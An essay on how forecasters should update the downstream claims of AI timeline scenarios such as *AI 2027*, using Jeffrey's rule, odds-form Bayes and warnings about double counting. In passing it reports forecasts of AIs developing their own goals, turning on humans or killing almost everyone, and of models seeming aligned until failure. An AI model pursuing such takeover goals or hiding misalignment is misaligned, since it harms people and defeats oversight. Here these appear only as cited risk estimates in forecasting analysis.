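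Marcus's claim that the whole scenario fails if one step fails holds only for a step that has no substitute, and only for the claims that depend on it. If China never steals the model, OpenBrain can still build superintelligence, with less pressure to hurry. If AIs never develop goals of their own, which Marcus thought quite possible, the race ending no longer follows, but the rapid progress before it still can happen.

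A missed deadline is also some evidence that automated coding won't arrive by the end of 2035. At the start, 30% of the futures have no automated coding by then. Once 2028 has passed without it, 700 futures remain and the share rises to 43%. Moving the whole forecast back a year after every missed date, with the same confidence as before, ignores this evidence.

When Kokotajlo revised his dates in December 2025, he treated the premise as delayed. He still expected basically the same sequence of events as in *AI 2027*, with perhaps an extra year or two and minor differences, such as a smaller lead for the top company.

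### When the conditional probabilities change too

Whether rigidity holds depends on why K became less likely. In the earlier example with a shared cause, superintelligence needed only modest advances in 300 of the 1,000 futures (the easy ones) and large advances in the other 700 (the hard ones). Suppose a run of failed projects convinces a forecaster that the chance of modest advances being enough is 15%, not 30%. The probability of K falls too, because automated coding is more common in easy futures. But hard futures now make up a larger share of the futures where K happens, so superintelligence is also less likely given K. The table compares this with a law that halves the chance of K in both easy and hard futures.

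| What lowers K | Pr(K) | Pr(S given K) | Pr(S given not K) | Pr(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 50% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Research looks harder | 22% | 40% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| A law blocks half of the cases | 15% | 50% | 6.6% | 13.1% |

In the second row, Jeffrey's rule with the old conditional probabilities would give about 15%, which is too high because the news about difficulty lowers S directly as well as through K. In the third row, the rule would give 11.8%, which is too low because the law has moved some easy futures into the group without K, and superintelligence can still arrive in those futures by another route. A forecaster who reads that an institute has halved its probability of K therefore needs to know why before applying the rule.

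In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) started from the norm that people should make their beliefs as accurate as they can. They showed that Jeffrey's rule violates their version of this norm unless rigidity holds, and worked out a different rule for cases where it doesn't. A forecaster with a handful of claims can usually take the simpler route of re-estimating the conditional probabilities or using finer groups, as in the table with easy and hard futures.

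Rigidity can fail just because time passes, without any surprising news. Suppose that in half of the 300 futures with K, automation comes before 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2030 in 60% of them. In the other half, automation comes during 2028, which leaves less time, and superintelligence follows by the same deadline in 40%. These average to the original 50%. But if 2028 begins and K hasn't happened yet, only the second half is left, so the forecaster should lower Pr(S given K) to 40%, even if their opinion of AI hasn't changed.

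If superintelligence arrives later, its consequences can also change, because people have more time to prepare. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the chance of catastrophe would be 20 points lower with a really good alignment team that has lots of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, given superintelligence, is 15% with the good team and 35% with the rushed one. If the chance of having the rushed team would be 80% with superintelligence by 2030 but 50% with a later date, the later date lowers the risk from 31% to 25%.

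That is much less than 20 points, and my invented 50% may be too high. Alexander's comparison combines the team's quality, computing power and time, but a delay guarantees only extra time, which a company could spend on better products. He also based his 20% chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate us on the current level of safety work. He put the chance at 50% if companies did only as much of that work as ordinary business incentives encourage. By his numbers, how hard companies work on safety matters at least as much as when the AI arrives.

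Part of Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the date. He hopes that AIs capable of solving the alignment problem will come before AIs capable of overpowering us, so that the first can help with the second. If both arrive three years late, they still arrive in the same order, so this reason for optimism is just as strong.

Kokotajlo's views show how much the reason for a delay can matter. In July 2026 he told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. His team had just published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to hold AI back and superintelligence arrives in 2040. He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if that plan is carried out. The two estimates don't cover quite the same event, but the gap is large. Most of the benefit seems to come from what people do during the decade. In the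 plan, AIs about as capable as human experts spend years working on alignment under close supervision. Kokotajlo said a decade probably wouldn't be enough with only human researchers. If superintelligence comes late because AI research turns out to be hard, those AIs won't exist for most of the wait, and on his view the extra years would help much less.

Delay can also make things worse, because computing power keeps growing while everyone waits. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if countries agreed to stop just short of self-improving AI and the agreement later collapsed, they would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and the takeoff would be faster. Under his plan, the countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal.

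If AGI comes later, job losses might be delayed by less than AGI itself. Weaker AI would have had more years to spread through offices, and regulators would have had more practice with it, so Alexander's diffusion gap could be shorter.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since it published the scenario, so we can check what it did with the downstream forecasts. The largest modelling change came in December 2025, when its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the 2027 date and moved the median for full coding automation about three to five years later.

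Little of the change in the forecast came from events. With median settings and superexponential growth, the old model had the superhuman coder arriving in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving early AI systems less credit for speeding up research. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and counting the computing power that experiments use added another. Changes to the parameters added the last year, of which only 0.6 years reflected slower AI progress than the team expected.

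The authors' own forecasts moved less. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder when he had said 2030. The year they each thought most likely moved even less. Before the next update, Lifland told AXRP that it was around 2028 or 2029 for both of them.

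Several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was. Anyone who relies on those reports will adjust the downstream claims too much, even if they use the right rule for adjusting them.

The team revised its takeoff forecast at the same time. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if AIs improved only in their judgement about which experiments to run. Growing computing power makes up for some of this, but the median takeoff is still slower than in the old model. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

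The change had two causes, only one of which involves the date. The first was a new estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves, based on how fast AIs have passed through the human range at other tasks. That estimate would apply regardless of when coding is automated. The second was that early dates and fast takeoffs go together in the model. Doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the old model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. Moving probability away from 2027 would therefore have made fast takeoffs less likely even if the team had changed nothing else.

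Kokotajlo wasn't sure that earlier automation of coding means a faster takeoff. If coding is automated late, he thought, more computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to succeed may be wasteful, with a lot of room for improvement. Takeoff could then be extremely fast. Lifland argued that early automation is a sign of easy research, which would make takeoff faster when automation comes early. Both effects could be real, and nobody has shown which is larger. A forecaster who can't decide between them should probably leave the takeoff estimate roughly unchanged when the automation date moves, and say so.

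Both men also thought the model's takeoffs were too slow, because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Lifland raised the chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%.

In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts also became about a year and a half earlier. The gap between the two milestones stayed the same, apart from small changes that made Kokotajlo's takeoff slightly faster.

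Leaving the gap between an automated coder and superintelligence almost unchanged was defensible, because the two reasons for expecting an automated coder sooner have opposite effects on takeoff, though the update doesn't make this argument. The main reason was that METR's time horizons had been doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half as the team had thought. If early coding is a sign of easy research, takeoff should be faster too. But Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. An automated coder that needs less skill would start further from superintelligence, which makes takeoff longer.

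The August 2026 update from AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly closer again and added new ways to estimate them. One is based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when they are 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Estimates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident.

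This time the modelled takeoff got slower while the date got earlier. The team had realised that a company can't use a better training method until it has trained a new model with it, and added this delay to the simulations. That is a good reason to forecast a slower takeoff, and it has nothing to do with when coding is automated, so the two forecasts can move in different directions without contradicting each other.

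The August update also made clear that the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier, only some of the team had assumed this. The small forecast has no such condition, so a reader can't copy the new numbers into it without adjusting them. Suppose K has a 30% chance at full speed and a 5% chance if governments slow AI down, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown. Then Pr(K) is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 25%.

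When the team revised its dates, it didn't revise its estimate of the danger. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* noted that the December update, unlike the original scenario, did not try to predict if or when AI might destroy humanity. The new model covers only how capable AIs become and how fast, so it doesn't include such a forecast. Headlines still included one. The *Guardian*, for example, reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity.

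A delay in the scenario also delays its catastrophic ending, so the headline wasn't absurd, but a delay doesn't by itself make the catastrophe less likely. On Kokotajlo's view of alignment, two or three extra years of mostly human research would change little, so he had reason to leave his risk estimate unchanged. Someone who agrees with Alexander might lower theirs by a few percentage points. By August, most of the extra time had disappeared from the forecast, so that person should have reversed most of the reduction.

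### A failed prediction on one branch

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that governments would come to treat AI as a matter of national security. In a mid-2026 scorecard of eight of his main predictions, three were on track, including enormous growth in investment. Four were still undecided, including AGI by 2027, and one was wrong.

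The wrong prediction was about open models, which anyone can download and run. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as the leading companies kept their best methods secret, giving the United States a lasting advantage. Instead, Chinese open models such as DeepSeek V4 were several months behind the best closed models and much cheaper. AI Futures Project put the gap between Chinese and American AI at about seven months in August 2026.

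The date of AGI depends very little on whether open models fade or flourish. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2027 the same probability either way, learning that they flourished doesn't change the forecast. The essay's geopolitical claims depend on it much more. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their models and methods like state secrets so that rivals couldn't get them. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy only delays the rival's access to the technology.

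How much a lead is worth depends on another premise, the speed of takeoff. At today's pace, a six-month lead is useful but hardly decisive. At the fiftyfold speed that *AI 2027* reaches in September 2027, six months would equal 25 years of research at today's pace. Someone who expects a takeoff that fast can accept that open models did not fade and still think the leading company's secrets are worth protecting. For someone who expects a slow takeoff, the fact that open models did not fade removes much of the case for locking down the labs.

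## What a fulfilled or failed prediction says about the premise

Jeffrey's rule lets a forecaster update the other claims when the probability of K changes, but the forecaster first needs a reason to change it. Early predictions can provide that reason, because many of a scenario's claims are about its first year or two, and readers can check those long before anyone knows whether AI will take over coding. How much a result should change the probability of K depends on how much more likely that result was if K is true than if K is false.

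### Bayes' rule in odds form

The small forecast needs one more claim:

- **R**: a leading AI company's revenue passes a set level by the end of 2027.

Suppose R has a probability of 0.8 if K is true and 0.5 if K is false. The second probability is as high as 0.5 because many customers would pay for AI that still can't do all the coding in a research lab.

The revenue passes the level in 240 of the 300 futures with K and in 350 of the 700 without it. If R happens, the forecaster keeps only those 590 futures, and K is true in 240 of them, or 41%. If the revenue falls short, 410 futures remain, and K is true in 60 of them, or 15%.

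Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the counting. From the definition of conditional probability,

Pr(K given R) = Pr(K) × Pr(R given K) / Pr(R)

and the same equation holds with "not K" in place of K. Dividing one by the other removes Pr(R) and leaves

new odds of K = old odds of K × Pr(R given K) / Pr(R given not K)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if the premise is true, divided by how probable it is if the premise is false. If R is fulfilled, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which raises the odds of K from 3:7 to 4.8:7, a probability of 41%. If R fails, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which lowers the odds to 1.2:7, or 15%. A ratio of 1 would leave the probability of K unchanged.

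The failure moves K by 15 points and the success by only 11, because R had a 59% chance to begin with and its failure would be the bigger surprise. If we weight the two results by their chances, we get back to where we started:

0.59 × 0.407 + 0.41 × 0.146 = 0.30

For any observation, a forecaster's current probability for the premise K should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a forecaster at 30% plans to move to 41% after good revenue but stay at 30% after bad revenue, for an average of 36%. They should either raise their current probability or be ready to lower it if revenue is bad.

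Jeffrey's rule gives the new probabilities of the other claims. As long as revenue is evidence about superintelligence only through K, the probability of S rises from 18.5% to 23% if R happens and falls to 12% if it doesn't.

Recording only a hit or a miss can discard most of the evidence. Suppose revenue ends up just below the set level, an outcome that had a 6% chance if K is true and a 5% chance if K is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the probability of K should rise to 34% even though R failed. The 15% figure is an average over narrow misses and much larger ones.

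### Predictions that the other side also makes

Some predictions are nearly certain whether or not the premise is true, so their success barely supports it, though their failure can be strong evidence against it. If AI companies have a 99% chance of releasing better coding models next year if K is true and a 95% chance if it is false, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and raises the probability of K from 30% to 31%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the probability from 30% to 8%.

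Even a strikingly precise prediction supports a premise only if people who reject the premise would have expected something else. For example, an astrologer may correctly forecast an eclipse to the minute, but anyone with an almanac can do the same, so the eclipse is no evidence for astrology.

A claim that was already true at publication has a probability of 1 on every view, so its likelihood ratio is 1. *AI 2027* describes a company that trains its model on a written specification of how the model should behave. When the team graded its predictions, it noted that this one was easy because it was already true at publication. Strictly, the practice could have stopped during the year, but hardly anyone on either side expected that. A fact known at publication can still be a good reason to believe a premise, but forecasters will normally have used it already to arrive at their 30%, so its appearance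 in the story adds no further evidence.

### Evidence for the story but not for the disputed part

Philosophers faced a version of this problem while trying to define when an observation supports a theory. Carl Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation* (1945) considers two principles that both sound reasonable. The first is that evidence for a theory is also evidence for whatever follows from the theory, and the second is that evidence for a claim is also evidence for any stronger theory that implies the claim.

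Together, the two principles imply that any evidence supports any claim. Rain is evidence that it is raining. If evidence for a claim also supports any stronger theory that entails the claim, then rain is evidence that it is raining and the moon is made of cheese. If evidence for a theory also supports each of the theory's consequences, then rain is evidence that the moon is made of cheese. Hempel kept the second principle and gave up the first.

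Hempel kept the principle that evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever that claim entails. Rudolf Carnap pointed out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) that this principle fails if "supports" means "raises the probability of". Suppose X and Y are independent claims with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, so their conjunction has a probability of 0.05. Learning that X is true raises the probability of the conjunction to 0.1, so X is evidence for the conjunction. But the probability of Y stays at 0.1, even though the conjunction entails Y.

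This is the problem of irrelevant conjunction, in which evidence for a theory also seems to support the conjunction of that theory with any unrelated claim. Bayesian philosophers mostly accept that it does, but argue that adding the claim weakens the support. John Earman showed in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that when a theory implies the evidence, the increase in the conjunction's probability equals the increase in the theory's probability multiplied by the probability of the added claim given the theory. Here the probability of X rises by 0.5, and that of the conjunction rises by 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. James Hawthorne and Branden Fitelson extended the argument in 2004 to evidence that the theory makes more likely but does not imply.

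The answer depends on how we measure support. If we divide the new probability by the old one, X and the conjunction have both doubled, so adding the irrelevant claim doesn't seem to reduce the support. A forecaster could then truthfully say that the year's events had doubled the probability of their scenario. But the same events would have doubled the probability of every other scenario that included X, however implausible, if they left the rest of it as likely as before.

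The claims in a real scenario are rarely independent. Suppose X has a 50% chance, and Y has a 15% chance with X and a 5% chance without it. Y then starts at 10%, and learning that X is true raises it to 15%. The probability of X and Y together doubles from 7.5% to 15%, but it would also double if the claims were independent, so we have to look at Y itself to see whether its probability has changed.

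In the small forecast, R raises the probability of the full story from 6% to 8%. But the chance of superintelligence given K is still 50%, and the chance of a government takeover given both is still 40%. Ben, who thought automated coding would achieve little, should become more confident that it will happen, but strong revenue gives him no reason to change his mind about what it would achieve.

Accurate predictions about coding agents make the whole story of *AI 2027* somewhat more probable, including the ending in which AIs kill almost everyone, because those agents are part of the story. But someone who accepts rapid automation and expects the AIs to do as they are told has learned little about whether that expectation is right. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can grade claims about alignment the way they grade test scores, since a model may seem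 aligned until something goes badly wrong.

### How AI 2027's predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The data stop at the end of 2025.

The numbers moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories of prediction. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, which the team considered a worse guide.

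OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, ahead of the $18 billion the scenario had the leading company earning by then. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run. The team's best guess was that no company had yet used substantially more computing power in one run than OpenAI had for GPT-4.5, but it was very unsure because companies say so little about this.

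The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes bugs taken from real software projects. The best score at publication was about 72%, and the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, an increase of less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

A forecast's grade can depend heavily on what counts as the prediction. METR's time horizons for coding grew at 1.04 times the expected pace if the prediction is a typical run of the team's model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The same growth was 0.66 times the expected pace if the prediction is the curve on the graph the team had shared, which contained an error.

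The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also behind the forecast, partly because the team's starting estimate had been too high. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The team therefore lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of the year was close to its old estimate for the beginning. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project argued that there had been significant progress during the year and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

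Measuring progress from a forecaster's mistaken starting estimate can give a low score to a nearly correct forecast of pace. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI speeds up research by 10% in April and predicts 20% for December, but the true figures turn out to be 3% and 12%. AI gained nine percentage points, close to the ten the forecaster expected. Measured from the mistaken 10%, however, it gained only two, a fifth of the predicted pace. Such a low score is evidence that the forecaster was wrong about where AI stood, and much weaker evidence that they were wrong about how fast it improves.

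The team judged most of the claims without numbers to be on pace. AI agents that book travel or order food appeared, but not many people used them. Coding agents worked more independently and saved people hours, though fewer people than expected gave them instructions through office chat programs. AI helped a lot with coding and less with the rest of AI research. The team thought the lead among American companies was two months at most, compared with three to nine months in the story.

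Some of these grades are debatable. In the scenario, AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The team listed this as a possible counterexample but had excluded incidents that users deliberately prompted, and users were partly responsible for this one. The team also graded the prediction about help with biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter safety levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level, which is a much weaker claim.

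The team then used the pace to date the takeoff. In the scenario, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for that, it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. Dividing by the 75% average instead, without the adjustment, would give August 2027 to December 2028.

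### What someone who rejected the premise would have expected

To turn these grades into likelihood ratios, we need a rival view. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published one, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Methods may improve quickly, but useful products take longer, and adoption takes longer still. They also distrust test scores. An AI can pass the bar exam and still be of limited use to a law firm, because most legal work is unlike answering exam questions.

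Narayanan and Kapoor gave no figures for 2025, so we have to guess what a reader who agreed with them would have predicted. Each ratio in the table is a rough judgement of the chance of a result if AI takes over all coding by the end of 2028, divided by its chance if the rival view is right and automating coding takes much longer.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result | On the rival view | Likelihood ratio |
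|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agents are unreliable and little used | On pace | Just as expected | 0.95 |
| Coding agents work more independently | On pace | Mostly expected | 1.2 |
| A written specification guides training | Already true | Certain | 1 |
| Computing power grows fast | Mostly on pace | Mostly expected | 1.05 |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Possible, but fast | 1.5 |
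| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | A miss is no surprise | 0.9 |
| AI speeds up AI research | Behind | Expected to be small | 0.7 |

If these results were independent, which they aren't, we could multiply the ratios to get about 1.13. A year of results, most of them on pace, would then raise the probability of K only from 30% to 33%.

Revenue is the entry most worth arguing about. Someone who thinks the rival view made that revenue half as likely as the table assumes would use a ratio of 3 and get 49% for K. The AI 2027 team takes revenue seriously, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it as one way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. But Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that nobody would buy AI. A company can pay for thousands of subscriptions years before it reorganises its work around them, so fast sales count less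 against their view than fast growth in customers' output would.

A survey of forecasters gives some idea of what other people expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers, analyses the answers. According to the team's grading, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be only about half of what it was. People who fill in such surveys probably follow AI closely and aren't a sample of sceptics, so if even they underestimated revenue this badly, a ratio above 1 for revenue seems right.

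### Whether the record counts for much

Critics find the grading unimpressive. Some of the predictions concerned the summer right after publication, and few people thought them radical at the time. A committed sceptic might have done about as well by extending recent trends, as the team had mostly done for 2025 and 2026. Getting that part right shows that a forecaster follows the field, which has some value, but the forecast doesn't place the disputed leap until 2027.

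The two camps have agreed on much of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together later in 2025, they accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists, and that scores on most existing tests would probably soon approach the maximum. If a prediction that both views make comes true, it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

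Lifland expects a good deal of evidence before then, though he thinks people will have to look carefully and run experiments to find it. He worries that without obvious, conclusive evidence, they won't change their minds.

Few sceptics expected the progress of the following year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. If people who doubted the premise expected less progress than occurred, the likelihood ratios for those results were above 1, whatever they now remember expecting.

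The AI 2027 team makes a different claim for its grading, that the pace of events offers an additional way to date the takeoff. A forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether the world is roughly following it, and then speeds up or slows down the rest to match. This method uses how late each step is, so it doesn't matter if everybody expected the steps.

The method is attractive because it uses many measures at once and doesn't need an estimate of the time horizon at which coding becomes automatic. But dividing the months by 0.65 gives a date for the takeoff only if the scenario's path does end in a takeoff and AI keeps moving at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. AI could run at two thirds of that pace through 2025 and 2026 and then get stuck on parts of research that none of the tests measured.

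We can use the three groups of futures from the example of late and missing automation to see how much evidence the pace gives for or against each. The probabilities in the middle column are invented.

| AI takes over all the coding | Before | Chance of seeing about two thirds of the pace | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 30% | 0.3 | 26.5% |
| 2029 to 2035 | 40% | 0.4 | 47% |
| Not by the end of 2035 | 30% | 0.3 | 26.5% |

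To get the last column, we multiply each starting probability by its chance of producing the result, then scale the three products so that they add up to 100%. The slower pace makes a delay more likely, but not lasting failure, because many futures that end in failure would have shown even slower progress by now, while others look normal until the obstacle appears. Different guesses would change the numbers, but we can seldom tell from a moderate pace whether a takeoff will come late or not at all. The team likewise guessed in February that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

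The measure that did badly in the grading has since produced the most striking result in favour of the premise. By November 2026 METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The team moved its forecasts much earlier as a result.

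Even the team's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months before, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The result was a failure for the team's model, but it can still be strong evidence for the premise, K. Suppose K had a 30% probability beforehand, and the result had an 8% chance if K is true and a 1% chance if K is false. The result's overall probability was then only about 3%, but the likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability of K to 77%.

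That calculation is sensitive to the smaller number, the 1% chance of seeing such a report if K is false. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress was anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and the share it attributed to AI was a guess. An estimate like that could come out high even if AI was contributing much less. If the chance was 3% instead of 1%, the probability of K rises only to 53%.

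Other evidence from inside AI companies counts against the premise. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the AIs completed much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would suggest, and that at OpenAI the gap had widened between June and October. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gap between test scores and real work, so the likelihood ratio of this finding for the premise should be below 1. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it had not published anything as detailed, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic alone. Both findings could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by doing a very large number of short tasks.

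## How the same evidence gets counted twice

The figure of 1.13 for the early predictions of *AI 2027* is right only if the results are independent once we know whether the premise is true. Some clearly aren't. AI companies buy chips with money from customers and investors, so one good year for the industry can make the predictions about revenue and computing power both come true.

Double counting means counting one piece of evidence more than once, or treating several pieces with a shared cause as independent. Forecasters do this when they multiply likelihood ratios without checking that the evidence is independent, use a conclusion to support the premise it depends on, or give extra weight to agreement among people who have all read the same graph.

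### Observations with a shared cause

The small forecast needs another claim about the AI industry:

- **D**: spending on data centres passes a set level by the end of 2027.

Like R, the claim about revenue, D has a probability of 0.8 if K is true and 0.5 if K is false, so its likelihood ratio is also 1.6. If both come true and we multiply the ratios, the odds of K become

3 × 1.6 × 1.6 : 7 = 7.68 : 7

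and the probability of K rises from 30% to 52%.

This assumes that strong revenue doesn't make high spending more likely, whether K is true or false. More realistically, D is nearly certain once R has happened, with a probability of 0.95 if K is true and 0.90 if K is false. The ratio for D after R is then only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of K from the 41% we get from revenue alone to 42%.

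We can check this by counting possible futures. For D's overall probability to stay at 0.8 with K and 0.5 without K, its probability when revenue falls short must be 0.2 with K and 0.1 without K.

| | K is true | K is false | Probability of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and D both happen | 228 | 315 | 42% |
| Only one of them happens | 24 | 70 | 26% |
| Neither happens | 48 | 315 | 13% |

Evidence against K can also be counted twice. If both claims fail, a forecaster who multiplies the ratios lowers K to 6%, when it should be 13%. Double counting therefore makes people move too far in whichever direction the evidence points, without favouring either side of the argument about AI.

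The table also shows that a nearly certain observation can be worth watching. If revenue passes its level but spending doesn't, the probability of K drops from 41% to 26%, because the usual link between the two has broken.

The error grows with the number of observations. An investment boom also raises chip sales, company valuations and orders for power plants. If we treated five such figures as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, they would raise the probability of K to 82%. If each figure after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.06, the probability is 46%.

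Multiplying the ratios for R and D is correct if the two are independent both when K is true and when K is false. They can still be correlated overall, because both are more common with K. If they were independent within the 300 futures with K and within the 700 without it, they would happen together in 367 futures, compared with the 348 we would expect from two unrelated claims with a 59% chance each. That correlation comes entirely from K, so it is no reason to stop multiplying.

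### Averaging the grades of AI 2027

Averaging can also count the same evidence twice. Of the 15 numerical predictions that AI Futures Project graded for 2025, seven were about computing power. The average pace across all 15 was 75% of the scenario's, and the median was 84%. Averaging by category instead gave 58 to 66%. The choice shifts the forecast by almost a year. Dividing the 21 months before the scenario's takeoff by 0.84 gives May 2027, and dividing by 0.58 gives April 2028.

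Predictions about computing power were mostly on pace, so they pull the average up. If those seven predictions averaged 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 58%. If the team had split the same growth in computing power into 14 predictions instead of seven, the overall average would have been 81%, even though the actual events were the same.

AI Futures Project prefers the categories because it considers computing power less central. Most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and there are more direct ways to measure what AI can do. This would justify giving computing power a low weight even if there had been only one prediction about it. The seven predictions also share a cause, which is not the team's reason but would justify grouping them even if computing power were the most important thing to measure. Both reasons support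 the same choice here. If the scenario had instead made seven predictions about closely related coding tests, the team's reason would not apply, but we should still group them because of their shared cause.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of AI Futures Project's grading gives some history behind the team's reason. It quotes Scott Alexander on earlier forecasts by the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of about 4, and 200% a year to a factor of about 240. Someone who graded those forecasts mainly on spending and chips would have given them high marks and missed the important error about algorithms.

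Averaging by category also has a weakness, because the result depends on which categories someone chooses. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Its biggest miss was on public awareness of AI. In the comments on Lifland and colleagues' update, someone defending the grading conceded that this category perhaps should not have counted towards the pace, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have given an earlier date.

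The update had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the clear miss on SWE-bench Verified. Old results may well be a poor guide to the current pace, but some of the rise from 65% could come from the change in the list of predictions.

### Counting hits

Some trackers give every prediction the same weight and count how many came true. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. Its author works on AI adoption and has no connection with the scenario's team. The post lists 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable.

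The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. If we leave out the predictions that nobody can test yet, the share is 61%. If we also leave out the emerging ones, it is 27 of 31, or 87%. These percentages don't measure how likely AI is to automate coding soon or how fast AI is improving.

The count also hides the post's own observation that most predictions about capabilities are running late while many about security and government are early. Only four predictions are labeled "behind", so many of the late ones are presumably labeled "emerging". For a forecaster interested in K, a late result on AI research matters much more than an early one on government contracts, but each counts as one prediction.

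One event can also fulfil several predictions. The tracker's main example of an early arrival is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws on its own. In *AI 2027*, an AI does this about a year later. A model with that ability gives its maker a reason to tighten security and the military a reason to take an interest in the company. A tracker could reasonably record the hacking, the tighter security and the military interest as three hits. But the last two are much less surprising once we know about the hacking, so they add little further evidence.

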